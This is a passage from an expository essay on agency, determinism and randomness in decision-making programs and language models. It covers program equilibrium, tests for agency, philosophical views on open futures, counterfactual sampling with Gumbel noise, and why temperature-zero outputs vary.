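An agent that uses probabilities has a similar problem. To work out its chance of getting $10 if it takes the $10, it divides the probability that it takes the $10 and gets $10 by the probability that it takes the $10. If it already knows that it will take the $5, both probabilities are zero, so the result is undefined.

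Demski and Garrabrant admit that their example is slightly rigged, because finding a proof can only lead the agent to take the $5. An agent that checks short proofs first and accepts any proof about both actions will take the $10. But if the world's program is more complicated, the shortest proof may again be misleading.

Demski and Garrabrant explain why making the agent less certain of what it will do often doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the agent almost always turns left, and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It may then expect turning right to be a disaster, because it would be malfunctioning. If that is why it turns left, its reasoning is wrong, even though both actions have some probability.

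Forcing the agent to try each action occasionally works better, because it can learn from what happens. This works only if the agent can't predict when it is about to experiment, but that doesn't require randomness. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent should take a different action if it is too sure of its next one, and a deterministic program can follow that rule.

Experiments can still mislead. In another of their examples, someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character or can read the applicant's code. A single unpredictable theft might go well because the interviewer can't foresee it, but a policy of stealing would cost the applicant the job. Trying theft at random therefore gives the wrong idea of the consequences of a policy of stealing.

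Deterministic programs can still choose sensibly. It is easy to write one that models only the notes, as the chess engine models only the board, and it will take the $10. But a general theory has to specify which parts of the world to vary along with the action, and this gets hard when the world contains copies or predictions of the agent. Demski and Garrabrant use the problem as evidence that we don't fully understand how anyone decides, since people who know they will take the $10 have no trouble taking it. They don't expect future machines to get stuck choosing between banknotes.

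### When it helps to be predictable

In matching pennies, Anna loses every round if Ben knows her rule. In other games, like the security guard's, she benefits if he knows it.

Demski and Garrabrant give an example with a card that is equally likely to be high or low. Alice looks at it and may show it to Bob, who then states the probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars. Bob's payoff rewards him for being honest, and he is good at working out how Alice thinks. If her policy is to show only low cards, she loses nothing when the card is low, but Bob will infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses a dollar when it is high, for an average loss of 50 cents. If her policy is never to show the card, Bob always answers one half, and she always loses 25 cents. This policy is better overall, but it requires her to hide a low card when showing it would save her 25 cents, and it works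 only because Bob can predict that she will.

Computer programs can make this kind of commitment visible by showing each other their code. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, applied this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Suppose the payoffs are:

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Anna cooperates | 3 each | Anna 0, Ben 5 |
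| Anna defects | Anna 5, Ben 0 | 1 each |

Whatever Ben does, Anna earns more by defecting, and the same is true for Ben. In the standard analysis of a single game, they both defect and earn 1, although each would have earned 3 if both had cooperated.

Now suppose that Anna and Ben each submit a program to play for them, and each program can read the other's text. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise. If Anna and Ben both submit it, they earn 3 each. If Anna submits anything else, Ben's program defects and she earns at most 1, so neither can gain by switching, which game theorists call an equilibrium. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit the basic idea, which Tennenholtz developed formally, to a 1988 paper by Howard.

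To cooperate, each program only needs to be able to check what the other will do. Neither needs trust or future rounds in which to punish a defector. If both programs instead tossed a fair coin whenever their texts matched, each player would average (3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4, or 2.25, which is less than the 3 each gets when both cooperate.

Tennenholtz extended the result to any game with finitely many players and options. Each player has a highest payoff she can still secure when the others try to minimize it. Any combination of strategies that gives every player at least that much can be an equilibrium, because the players can submit programs that compare their texts, play the combination if the texts match, and punish any player whose text differs. Some of these strategies are mixed, so the programs output probabilities and the actions are drawn afterwards. Like a language model's network, each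 program is deterministic, even though the final action may be random.

Comparing texts is fragile, since an extra space in one program makes both defect. It is also an equilibrium for both players to submit programs that always defect, so cooperation isn't guaranteed. A less fragile program cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Given enough time, two such programs cooperate even if their texts differ, by Löb's theorem, which is also why the other agent takes the $5.

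Random numbers offer another solution. Suppose each program simulates the other and copies its choice. The simulated program must then simulate the first, and so on forever. But if each program has a 1% chance of cooperating without simulating the other, the chain ends after about 100 simulations on average, and every program in it cooperates. Randomness is useful here, although a pseudorandom generator would be enough if it supplied a new number for each simulation.

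### Testing whether something is an agent

So far we have called things agents because we knew how they worked or because it was convenient. That standard is too loose, because anyone can describe a falling stone as wanting to reach the ground. Several researchers have tried to define precisely what distinguishes agents from other things.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a system as a device by giving a rule from inputs to outputs, and as an agent by giving a goal that it pursues. Each kind of description gives some probability to the behaviour we have observed. If we start by considering the two kinds equally likely, then

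P(agent) = G / (G + D)

where G is the average probability that the agent descriptions give to the behaviour, and D is the average for the device descriptions.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device descriptions, each move depended on the last move and whatever was in front of the triangle. In the agent descriptions, the triangle headed for one of the balloons but could make mistakes. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent descriptions fitted about 900 times better. They also fitted much better when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the 36 it needed. When the triangle ran in circles, the device descriptions fitted hundreds of millions of times better.

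Orseau and colleagues also had the triangle move at random for 100 steps. Neither the agent description nor the device description fitted well, and the calculation gave a 92% probability that the triangle was a device. So random movement didn't make it look more like an agent. Under their formula, an agent that makes no mistakes can also be completely deterministic, as long as it never has to choose between equally good actions.

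They agree with Dennett that a thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting". The policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is a clearer case. The network can play well by reacting to the board without searching ahead. A full mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts much of its behavior.

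Kenton, Kumar and colleagues objected in *Discovering Agents* (2022) that this approach considers only what a system actually does, so a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe might count as an agent with the goal of stopping the water. They proposed that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. By this definition the rock isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

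One of their examples is a mouse on the middle of three squares. It tries to go left or right, but the floor is icy, and one time in four it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it tries to go left, the probability is 0.3. Suppose we then move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and let the mouse learn this. If the mouse starts going left, its earlier choice to go right wasn't just a habit.

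The same method can identify the mouse's goal. We change the ice so that the mouse usually slips, and it learns to aim away from the cheese. Then we give it the cheese wherever it ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

We can apply this test to a thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 17. Switching the heater on warms the room by 2 degrees in the next ten minutes, and leaving it off lets the room cool by 1. Then an electrician replaces the heater with a cooler that lowers the temperature by 2 degrees when it is on. The thermostat still switches the cooler on, because 17 is less than 20, and the room gets colder. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that a thermostat by itself is not an agent.

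A planner does better. This program receives a description of what the switch does, predicts the temperature after each action, and picks the action that brings the room closer to 20 degrees. With the heater, it predicts 19 degrees if the switch is on and 16 if it is off, so it turns the switch on. With the cooler, it predicts 15 if on and 16 if off, so it leaves the switch off. For comparison, we can add a thermostat that does the opposite of its rule one time in ten, at random.

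| Controller | With the heater | With the cooler | Adapts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | on | on | No |
| Thermostat with a random element | on 90% of the time | on 90% of the time | No |
| Planner | on | off | Yes |

The planner passes the test although it is deterministic, and the random thermostat fails. Kenton and colleagues write a decision rule as a deterministic function of the available information and a random variable, just as a language model's output is a function of the prompt and u. An agent may use the random variable, but the test doesn't require it to.

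The planner passes only because it detects that the device has changed. If its description of the switch were fixed in its code, it would fail like the thermostat, and an engineer would have to rewrite it. Kenton and colleagues accept this consequence, and consider the thermostat and its designers together to be an agent, because the designers would have built it differently for a cooler. Similarly, when a program learns by trial and error, they usually count the training process as an agent, but usually not the policy it produces once training has stopped. A program can still pass without its code changing, as the planner does.

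So the verdict depends on where we draw the system's boundary. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is unavoidable. It starts from four conditions for agency: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. Checking any of these requires a choice that the system itself doesn't determine. We can count a program's pseudorandom generator as part of the agent or as part of its environment. We can say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, unless we adopt a principle that rules out such trivial goals.

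Their point about adaptation explains much of the suspicion of deterministic programs. We can call a fixed policy adaptive because it gives different actions for different inputs, or call it a fixed function that never adapts because it always gives the same action for the same input. Someone who says that a deterministic program "only follows its rule" is relying on the second description. But if we count everything that has ever happened to a program as its input, a deterministic program that learns is a fixed function too, and even a program that tosses coins is a fixed function from its history to probabilities. By this standard, no program adapts, so the objection doesn't apply specifically to deterministic ones.

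Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. They offer a philosophical argument rather than a formal proof, and they admit that nobody has settled which principles should guide the choices. Some choices are clearly more useful than others. Knowing whether a heating controller would adapt helps us predict whether it will work with a new device, while saying that a rock has the goal of being a rock gives us no such help.

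### Whether agency needs an open future

Some philosophers would reject all of these tests because they think a real agent must be able to bring about more than one future. Helen Steward defended this view in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012). She holds that "agency itself is incompatible with determinism" (quoted in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, 2024). She thinks that most animals, and perhaps all, are agents too.

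1. When an agent acts, it settles something that was not settled before, such as whether a dog goes through a door.
2. If the universe is deterministic, the distant past and the laws of nature have already settled everything.
3. Nothing is then left for the dog to settle, so the dog isn't an agent.
4. But dogs and people are agents, so the universe isn't deterministic.

Steward would object to the chess engine in the same way, because the position and the program settle the move before the search starts, and the search only carries it out. Yudkowsky's sense of "could" doesn't answer this objection. It requires only that the agent hasn't finished working out what it will do, while Steward means that the future itself is open.

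The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell reached a similar view from biology in *Free Agents* (2023). He argues that physics doesn't fix everything in advance, and that this leaves room for an organism's organisation, including its reasons, to determine what happens. On his account, nervous systems also use their own noise, for instance to generate options for the animal to choose from.

Neither view implies that adding a source of randomness to a program makes it an agent. Steward and Mitchell want the outcome to be up to the agent, and an undetermined outcome may not be up to anyone. If radioactive decay determines which of two moves a program makes, the move wasn't settled in advance, but the program didn't settle it. So a language model that draws its random numbers from a quantum device is hardly any closer to what they have in mind than one with a fixed seed.

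Their position also makes agency depend on an unsettled question in physics. Most physicists describe quantum events as random, but some interpretations of quantum mechanics are deterministic and make the same predictions. If one of those is right, Steward's argument implies that no dog has ever gone through a door of its own accord, even though dogs behave just as they always have. She would take our confidence that dogs act as evidence against those interpretations, but it seems more reasonable to conclude that we recognise agency by something other than the physics. The averaging argument also suggests that an open future isn't necessary for performing well, so Steward could accept that a deterministic machine might do everything an agent does, yet still deny that it is one.

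List tries to keep the requirement that an agent has real alternatives while allowing physics to be deterministic. He defines free will by three conditions: the system must act on goals and something like beliefs, it must sometimes have several possible actions, and its goals and beliefs must make the difference to what it does. The second condition is the hardest for a deterministic program to meet.

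List answers that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the system. In the rain-and-snow sampler, for example, only one word can come next if our description includes u, but either can if it doesn't. So a system that is deterministic when described in full detail can be indeterministic when described more coarsely. List argues that we should judge an agent's options at the level where we describe its beliefs, goals and choices, because that is the level at which we explain what it does. When economists explain why a shopper bought rice, they assume she could have bought pasta, and they don't ask what every particle in her brain was doing.

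Steward could reply that leaving out details doesn't create alternatives. A roulette ball also has 37 possible destinations if we ignore its speed, and nobody thinks the ball has options. List can answer that the ball fails his first condition, since we gain nothing by crediting it with goals. But this doesn't fully meet the objection, because an agent's beliefs and goals may also leave only one sensible action, as they do for the chess engine once it has its scores. List always orders a soft drink in restaurants, and his friends can predict it, yet he says he could order wine. That seems right, probably because wine is on the menu and he would order it if he wanted it. This sense of "could" is close to Yudkowsky's, and it doesn't need indeterminism at any level.

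List applies the same conditions to AI. He says a system has free will in a practical sense if treating it as an agent that chooses is the best way to explain what it does. The system doesn't need indeterministic algorithms, unpredictable behaviour or consciousness. He treats moral responsibility as a separate question. He takes seriously the objection that a language model may give inconsistent answers to different users, because this could mean that it has no stable beliefs. Here, variation in the answers is a reason to doubt that the model has free will, though the student in the first section might have offered it as a sign of freedom.

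List doesn't think that a thermostat or a chess computer qualifies. He says we can explain a chess computer just as well by a rule that takes each position to the next, without mentioning choice. This is convincing for the thermostat, whose rule fits in a sentence, but less so for a strong chess engine. Nobody can write out the engine's rule position by position, and List concedes in a footnote that the rule may have to refer to the engine's objective, in which case the explanation still includes a goal. As Dennett said, an opponent who wants to predict the engine's next move is usually better off looking for the best one. By List's own standard, a strong engine has a better claim to be choosing than he allows.

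## 2019 to 2026: what sampling does to a language model

Researchers who study language models disagree about whether the student was right to call her chatbot nondeterministic. It is a fair question, though the answer matters little if intelligence and agency don't depend on determinism.

In the 2026 conference paper *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers distinguishes a literal and an idealised reading of the sampler. On the literal reading, the sampler runs on an ordinary computer and takes its numbers from a pseudorandom generator, so the prompt and seed together determine the model's output. On the idealised reading, each token is a random variable with the probabilities that the network computes, regardless of how the draw is programmed.

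Mathematical work usually adopts the idealised reading. *Large Language Models*, for example, writes each new token as an exact draw from the model's distribution, with no seed in the formula. Hydari and Iqbal accept both descriptions. They compare the sampler to a Monte Carlo simulation, a calculation based on many random trials, which users describe in terms of probabilities even though they can repeat a run exactly if they keep the seed. Hydari and Iqbal also think it is imprecise to call the network inherently stochastic, because the same network can often run with greedy decoding instead.

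*Words as Difference Makers* gives a good reason for a language model to output probabilities. The next word depends partly on the speaker's psychology and on real-world circumstances that the text doesn't mention, so nobody should expect a model to predict it with certainty. But this reason for computing probabilities doesn't tell us how to describe sampling from them.

If the generator is good, the two readings imply the same expected frequency for each answer to any one prompt. They differ on what the model would have output if the prompt had been different, and on which answers it can output at all.

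### One distribution, several kinds of noise

Suppose that after "Tomorrow it will" the network gives "rain" a probability of 0.5, "snow" 0.3 and "hail" 0.2. As in the earlier example with two tokens, a sampler can pick a token by looking up one number u on a ruler. Here "rain" runs from 0 to 0.5, "snow" from 0.5 to 0.8 and "hail" from 0.8 to 1. This method is called inverse transform sampling, and u is the sampler's only source of chance, or noise.

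The Gumbel-max trick, named after the statistician Emil Gumbel, uses a separate piece of noise for each token.

1. Draw a number u between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary.
2. Turn each one into noise with the formula g = −ln(−ln u), where ln is the natural logarithm.
3. Add each token's noise to the logarithm of its probability p.
4. Output the token with the highest total.

| Token | p | u | g | ln p + g |
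|---|---|---|---|---|
| rain | 0.5 | 0.30 | −0.19 | −0.88 |
| snow | 0.3 | 0.80 | 1.50 | 0.30 |
| hail | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.37 | −1.24 |

Here the output is "snow". To see why the trick gives the right probabilities, imagine that each token has an alarm clock that goes off at random, at an average rate of 0.5 times an hour for rain, 0.3 for snow and 0.2 for hail. The chance that a clock goes off first is its share of the combined rate, so the rain clock is first half the time. If we set each clock's time to −ln u divided by p, the token with the highest total is always the one whose clock goes off first.

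Both methods output "snow" 30% of the time, so you couldn't tell from the outputs which one the programmer had used. But the answer to a counterfactual question, which asks what would have happened if something had been different, can depend on the method. Suppose the output was "snow", and we want to know what it would have been, with the same noise, if the prompt had been "Tomorrow in the hills it will". For that prompt, the network gives rain a probability of 0.2, snow 0.5 and hail 0.3.

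If the sampler used the ruler, u must have been between 0.5 and 0.8, because the output was "snow". On the new ruler, snow runs from 0.2 to 0.7 and hail from 0.7 to 1, so the output would have been "snow" with probability 2/3 and "hail" with probability 1/3. If the programmer had put hail first on the new ruler, followed by rain and snow, the output would certainly have been "snow".

With Gumbel noise, the token would also certainly have been "snow". Its probability grew by a larger factor than any other token's, so if "snow" had the highest total before, it still does. Michael Oberst and David Sontag introduced this property, called counterfactual stability, in 2019 for models of step-by-step decisions.

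| How the sampler makes the draw | Rain | Snow | Hail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler: rain, snow, hail | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Ruler: hail, rain, snow | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gumbel noise | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| New random numbers | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The network's probabilities for both prompts are the same in every row. The answers differ only because of sampler details that never show up in ordinary use.

### Replaying the noise

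Two research groups have used Gumbel noise to ask counterfactual questions about real language models. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) asked what a model would have output if the prompt, or an earlier word of its answer, had been different.

Restarting from the same seed isn't always enough for this. If we change the twentieth token of an answer and feed the text so far back in as a prompt, the generator starts from the beginning, so the next token gets the random number that originally chose the first token, and each later token also gets the wrong number. Chatzi and colleagues therefore saved the generator's state at each token, which takes very little memory, and used it to recreate the noise.

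They had Llama 3 8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, write a story about Captain Lyra, who searches for a magical island. They then changed her name to Maeve in the opening sentence and regenerated the rest. With new noise, the story diverged after a few tokens. When they reused the original noise, the next sentence stayed the same, but the ending changed. In the original story, Lyra reaches for the treasure, watches the island fade and realises that she has lost everyone she loved. In the new one, Maeve wishes for her lost sweetheart and gets him back.

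Since the noise was the same, the new name must have changed the ending by changing the network's probabilities. This is the method's main advantage, because with new random numbers nobody could tell whether the name or the numbers had changed the ending. The group repeated the comparison with 4,000 altered answers to questions from real users, and texts generated with the old noise stayed closer to the originals on average.

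They also had the model invent 114 people for a census, then changed each person's sex or race and regenerated what came after it. Most of the men would have had lower incomes as women, while the women's incomes as men would sometimes have been higher and sometimes lower. The average change doesn't depend on Gumbel noise, because new random numbers would give the same average apart from sampling error. But the number of men who would have earned less does depend on it, because counting them requires pairing each man with one particular alternative, and another sampler with the same probabilities could pair them differently.

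In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) kept the prompt and changed the network to see how a given sentence would have turned out if an edited version of the model had generated it. Their method works without a record of the original noise because it draws noise that could have produced the sentence. In the alarm clock example, we know the snow clock went off first, so we draw a random time for it and then later times for the other two.

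One of their edits was meant to make GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI model, place the Louvre in Rome. They first tested the edit on sentences that began with five words from random Wikipedia articles, which should have had nothing to do with the Louvre. Replaying the noise through the edited model still changed 10 to 15% of the text, measured by how many changes it takes to turn one version into the other. They then replayed the noise for 75 sentences in which the original model had placed the Louvre in Paris. Of the new versions, 54.6% mentioned Rome and 45.4% still mentioned Paris. Other details changed along with the city. One sentence had said that Bernard le Gendre established the Louvre in Paris in 1308, and the new version credited Pope Hadrian and gave the date as 1108.

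The 45.4% probably overstates how often the edited model would place the Louvre in Paris with new random numbers. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that replaying Gumbel noise always raises the probability of the token that originally appeared. In the weather example, it raised the probability of "snow" from 0.5 to 1. Because Ravfogel and colleagues selected sentences that mentioned Paris, the replayed noise favoured Paris again. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which generates alternative versions of student writing, uses this tendency to make the recovered noise an adjustable control on how closely a new text resembles the old one.

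Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that a model's probabilities don't determine its counterfactuals. They chose Gumbel noise partly because it is simple and partly because psychologists have long described human choice in a similar way, as picking the option with the highest noisy score. Neither reason is evidence about the sampler that produced a particular text.

### Beckers's theorem

Beckers objects that this approach is neither literal nor idealised. It includes the details of the sampler, as the literal reading does. But it also replaces the model's real sampler with a Gumbel one and treats the result as the same model, which makes sense only if those details don't matter.

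He compares two kinds of causal model. A nondeterministic causal model has variables, arrows that show which variables directly affect which others, and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. A deterministic causal model adds hidden noise variables, which have their own probabilities, and a function that determines everything else from the noise and the prompt. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the standard theory of counterfactuals for deterministic causal models, in which probabilities reflect only our ignorance.

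We use evidence differently in the two kinds of model. In a deterministic causal model, we learn something about the hidden noise from an output and carry that knowledge over to the imagined case, as we did with the fact that u was between 0.5 and 0.8. A nondeterministic causal model has no hidden noise to learn about. We learn from a run only that these causes had this result on this occasion. If the causes had been different, the ordinary probabilities would apply.

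Beckers then proves that a language model's counterfactual answer has the same distribution as an ordinary answer.

1. The probabilities for each token depend on the whole text before it, including the prompt.
2. A run tells us which token followed each of the texts that occurred in that run.
3. If the prompt had been different, none of those exact texts would have occurred.
4. So the run tells us nothing about the imagined case, and every token has its ordinary probability.

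In symbols,

P*(y* | x, y, x*) = P(y* | x*)

where x and y are the actual prompt and answer, x* is the other prompt, and y* is a possible answer to it. P* is the probability that the answer would have been y*, and P is the ordinary probability. To find out what a model might have output for another prompt, we can simply give it that prompt, several times if we want to estimate the probabilities. This works even for commercial models whose samplers are secret. With greedy decoding, everyone already agrees that it is the right method.

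Beckers seems to overlook an exception to step 3 of his proof. Suppose the prompt is "Tomorrow it" and the model continues with "will snow". If the prompt had instead been "Tomorrow it will", the last token would follow the same text as before, so by Beckers's rule it should still be "snow". He could avoid this by counting the point at which the prompt ends as one of the causes of every token. The theorem holds as stated for prompts that differ in any other way.

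### Why the choice of noise matters

Beckers uses a small example to show how much a deterministic rewriting can add to what the probabilities tell us. Suppose a model answers only "yes" or "no". It outputs "yes" to 30% of polite requests and to 60% of blunt ones. We can describe its noise by what it makes the model do in each case, and at least two sets of probabilities for the noise fit these figures:

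| Effect of the noise | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" only if the request is polite | 30% | 0% |
| "Yes" only if the request is blunt | 60% | 30% |
| "Yes" to both | 0% | 30% |
| "No" to both | 10% | 40% |

A user makes a polite request and gets a "yes", and we want to know how likely it is that a blunt request would have got a "no". The probability is 100% in version A, because the noise must have been the kind that gives "yes" only to polite requests, and 0% in version B, because it must have been the kind that gives "yes" to both. We couldn't determine which version is right from any experiment on the outputs. A nondeterministic causal model gives 40%, the ordinary chance of a "no" to a blunt request.

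Beckers presents the example for any two different probabilities, but version A is possible only if they add up to 100% or less. If the model said "yes" to 50% of polite requests and 90% of blunt ones, at least 40% of the noise would give "yes" to both. The probability of a "no" could then be at most 20%. So the ordinary probabilities can narrow the range of possible answers, but not to a single one.

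Beckers thinks that settling the matter by looking at the real sampler would answer a question nobody is asking. Suppose a model takes its seed from the clock, and somebody runs it on a Tuesday. On the literal reading, the most likely output for a different prompt could change completely between that Tuesday and the Wednesday, but the day is irrelevant to what the person wants to know. Beckers points out that computer scientists usually idealise programs that use random numbers for the same reason, taking the probabilities as basic and ignoring how the computer produces them.

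Beckers accepts that the work on Gumbel noise answers the narrower question of what the model might have output if the prompt had been different and the answer had stayed close to the original. Keeping the answer close to the original is useful for some purposes, but it hinders explanation. Someone who asks why a model refused a request may look for a tiny change to the prompt that would have made it comply, and a method that favours similar answers makes such a change harder to find.

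Beckers also shows how to require stability without hidden noise. His method rules out every alternative whose probability grew by no more than that of the actual output, then rescales the probabilities of the rest. In the weather example, this leaves only "snow", as Gumbel noise does. In another example, taken from earlier work, three outputs have probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the middle one occurs. A different input would have given them probabilities of 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Stability rules out neither of the two outputs that are still possible, so Beckers keeps 0.4 and 0.6. Gumbel noise gives 0.35 and 0.65, and he sees no reason for the difference except the choice of noise.

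### What the intended reading assumes

Beckers calls the idealised reading the intended one. This assumes, usually correctly, that people care about a model's probabilities rather than the particular numbers behind an answer. A chatbot company that changed the order of the tokens on the ruler wouldn't think it had a new product.

But some people care about one particular run. Hydari and Iqbal recommend fixed seeds for investigating incidents. If an AI agent cancels the wrong order, an engineer with the saved seed and a copy of everything the agent read can replay the run, then remove one line from the agent's instructions and see whether the same run would still have gone wrong. She is asking the literal question, and it has a definite answer. Beckers says this isn't possible in practice because a language model keeps no record of its steps. That is a problem for a customer of an online service,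 but it needn't be for whoever runs the sampler, since Chatzi and colleagues saved the generator's state with almost no overhead.

The Tuesday argument therefore shows that the literal reading is rarely useful, not that it is false. The exact moment of a coin toss also affects how the coin lands, even though we ignore the timing because we can't use it.

Beckers's account also assumes that nothing about the draw carries over from one prompt to another. Suppose someone asks a model for a random number from 1 to 1,000 and gets 417, and that every number was equally likely and would also have been equally likely under a slightly different wording. If the Gumbel noise is held fixed, the other wording would certainly have produced 417 too, while on Beckers's account the probability is one in 1,000. If the computer chose its seed before it received the prompt, it seems natural to keep the seed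 fixed when we imagine a different prompt. But if a quantum device made the draw after the prompt arrived, there is no reason to expect the same result.

The idealised reading also requires a generator good enough for the network's probabilities to describe what happens. The sixteen-number generator from the rain-and-snow example isn't good enough, because it always produces 15 after 12. A sampler that uses u = 0.75 for one token therefore always uses u = 0.9375 for the next. The network's probabilities are then wrong for pairs of tokens, even if they are right for each token separately.

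Even with a perfect generator, someone has to decide which distribution is intended. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains that sampling from the network's full distribution can produce bad text, because the sampler occasionally picks a very unlikely token. If nonsensical tokens have a total probability of just 0.1% at each step, a 1,000-token answer has a 63% chance of containing at least one. Programmers therefore often restrict the sampler to the k most likely tokens (top-k sampling) or to the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to some total (top-p sampling). Beckers treats each choice of settings as effectively a different model, which is consistent but means that the network and its settings together determine the intended distribution.

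### Answers that no seed can produce

The two readings also differ on which answers are possible. Suppose a service picks a new 128-bit seed for every request and uses it for the whole answer. Each seed produces one answer to a given prompt, so the service can produce at most 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) different answers to that prompt, however long it runs.

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^4,699 different texts of 1,000 tokens, and even the possible nine-token texts outnumber the seeds. If the sampler can choose any token at each step, every 1,000-token text has a nonzero probability on the idealised reading, but almost all of them are impossible on the literal reading.

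Most of the texts that no seed can produce are gibberish, but most good answers can't be produced either. Suppose that at each step of a 1,000-token answer, the network gives two sensible tokens a probability of one half each. There are then 2^1,000 equally likely answers, or about 10^301, and the seeds can produce at most one in 10^262 of them. Each answer has a probability of 2^−1,000 under the idealised reading, but its actual probability is either zero or at least 2^−128.

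A computer with unlimited time could detect this by trying every seed and listing the answers. At a billion seeds a second, it would need about 10^22 years. It could also wait for a repeated answer. Two identical 1,000-token answers would be overwhelming evidence of a limited supply of seeds, because true coin tosses would practically never produce them. But a repeat becomes likely only after about 2^64 requests, which would take more than half a million years at a million requests a second.

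If the generator is cryptographically strong, no efficient test can distinguish its output from coin tosses, including any test that reads the answers. The strength of all such generators depends on unproved assumptions. With such a generator, the idealised reading can be wrong about almost every individual text and still be right about everything an observer without the seed could feasibly check.

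Some samplers could be distinguished from truly random ones. A sampler with a 32-bit seed can give only about 4.3 billion possible answers to a prompt, and a repeat becomes more likely than not after about 77,000 requests. A popular service could receive the same question that many times. A generator built for speed may also have patterns that a test could find much sooner, even with a long seed.

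### Wording and decisions

People often care only about the decision that a text expresses. Suppose someone asks a model whether 91 is prime. It might reply "No, 91 is 7 times 13", "91 isn't prime, because 7 divides it", or any of a huge number of other sentences. Each exact wording may have a probability below one in a million, while all the wordings that mean "no" have a total probability of 99.9%. The prompt then almost fixes the decision, even though the exact text is highly unpredictable.

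A small difference in wording can also change what an agent does. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of an agent that searches a database for customers whose status is "active" on one run, and for those whose status is "active" or "pending" on another. The two queries differ by only a few tokens but return different sets of customers. Hydari and Iqbal therefore recommend keeping differences in wording separate from differences in what an agent does.

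Sampling can change a language model's decisions as well as its wording, at least in small models. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) repeated standard multiple-choice questions and reports that small models often answered inconsistently. Each answer was a single letter, so differences in wording couldn't be mistaken for different answers.

How consistent a model looks also depends on how many times we ask. If it gives its most common letter 90% of the time, ten runs will all produce that letter only 35% of the time. If it gives that letter 99% of the time, all ten runs will match 90% of the time. A model can therefore look deterministic in a short test and still give a different answer to one user in a hundred.

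Many recent models generate a long passage of reasoning before they answer, which makes it harder to tell which random draws determine the answer. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) has models play a version of matching pennies with and without this reasoning. A model that doesn't reason first answers with a single token, so one draw determines its choice, whereas for a model that does, the sampler first draws many tokens of reasoning, any of which could affect the choice.

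Suppose that half of these passages conclude in favour of heads and half in favour of tails, and that the final token matches the conclusion 99% of the time. Given only the prompt, the model shows heads half the time, as Anna should when she plays against Ben. But its choice is almost fixed once it has written the reasoning, so Ben would win 99% of the rounds if he could read the reasoning before choosing his side of the coin.

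## 2024 to 2026: different answers without sampling, and whether the variation adds ability

On many commercial services, a language model at temperature zero sometimes gives different text for the same prompt. Greedy decoding, which is used at that setting, draws no random numbers, so on both the literal and the idealised reading the text should be the same every time.

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, eight sets of multiple-choice questions ten times each, with the temperature at 0 and a fixed seed. On some sets, a model's best run scored up to 15 percentage points higher than its worst. GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs on only half of 100 college mathematics questions, and its wording varied between runs on every question. On an easier task, working out whether a route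 ends where it began, it gave the same answer every time on 99.6% of questions, although the wording matched in all ten runs on only 46%.

These models ran on other companies' machines, so Atil and colleagues couldn't confirm the cause, but they suspected the methods providers use to serve many customers quickly. When they ran Llama-3-8B on their own processors without any of those methods, its output didn't vary.

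### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, 1,000 + 4 makes 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Rounding removes the other two 4s in the same way, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the numbers in pairs instead, the first pair again rounds to 1,000 and the second makes 8. The total is then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

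Language models often run in a format called BF16, which keeps only eight binary digits of each number, or between two and three decimal digits. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, use the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1, where the total depends on the order of addition. Just above 1, BF16 numbers are 1/128, or about 0.0078, apart. The two small numbers add up to 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so adding them first gives a total of 1.0078 after rounding. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1 after rounding, and then adding 0.0027 also gives 1. In FP32, which has twice as many bits, both orders give the same total here, though other sums can still differ in their last digits.

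A network performs an enormous number of additions to score the next token. Changing their order therefore tends to change the scores slightly.

### How other people's requests change an answer

A program that always added in the same order would still give the same result every time. On a busy service, the order changes because of how graphics processors (GPUs) divide up their work.

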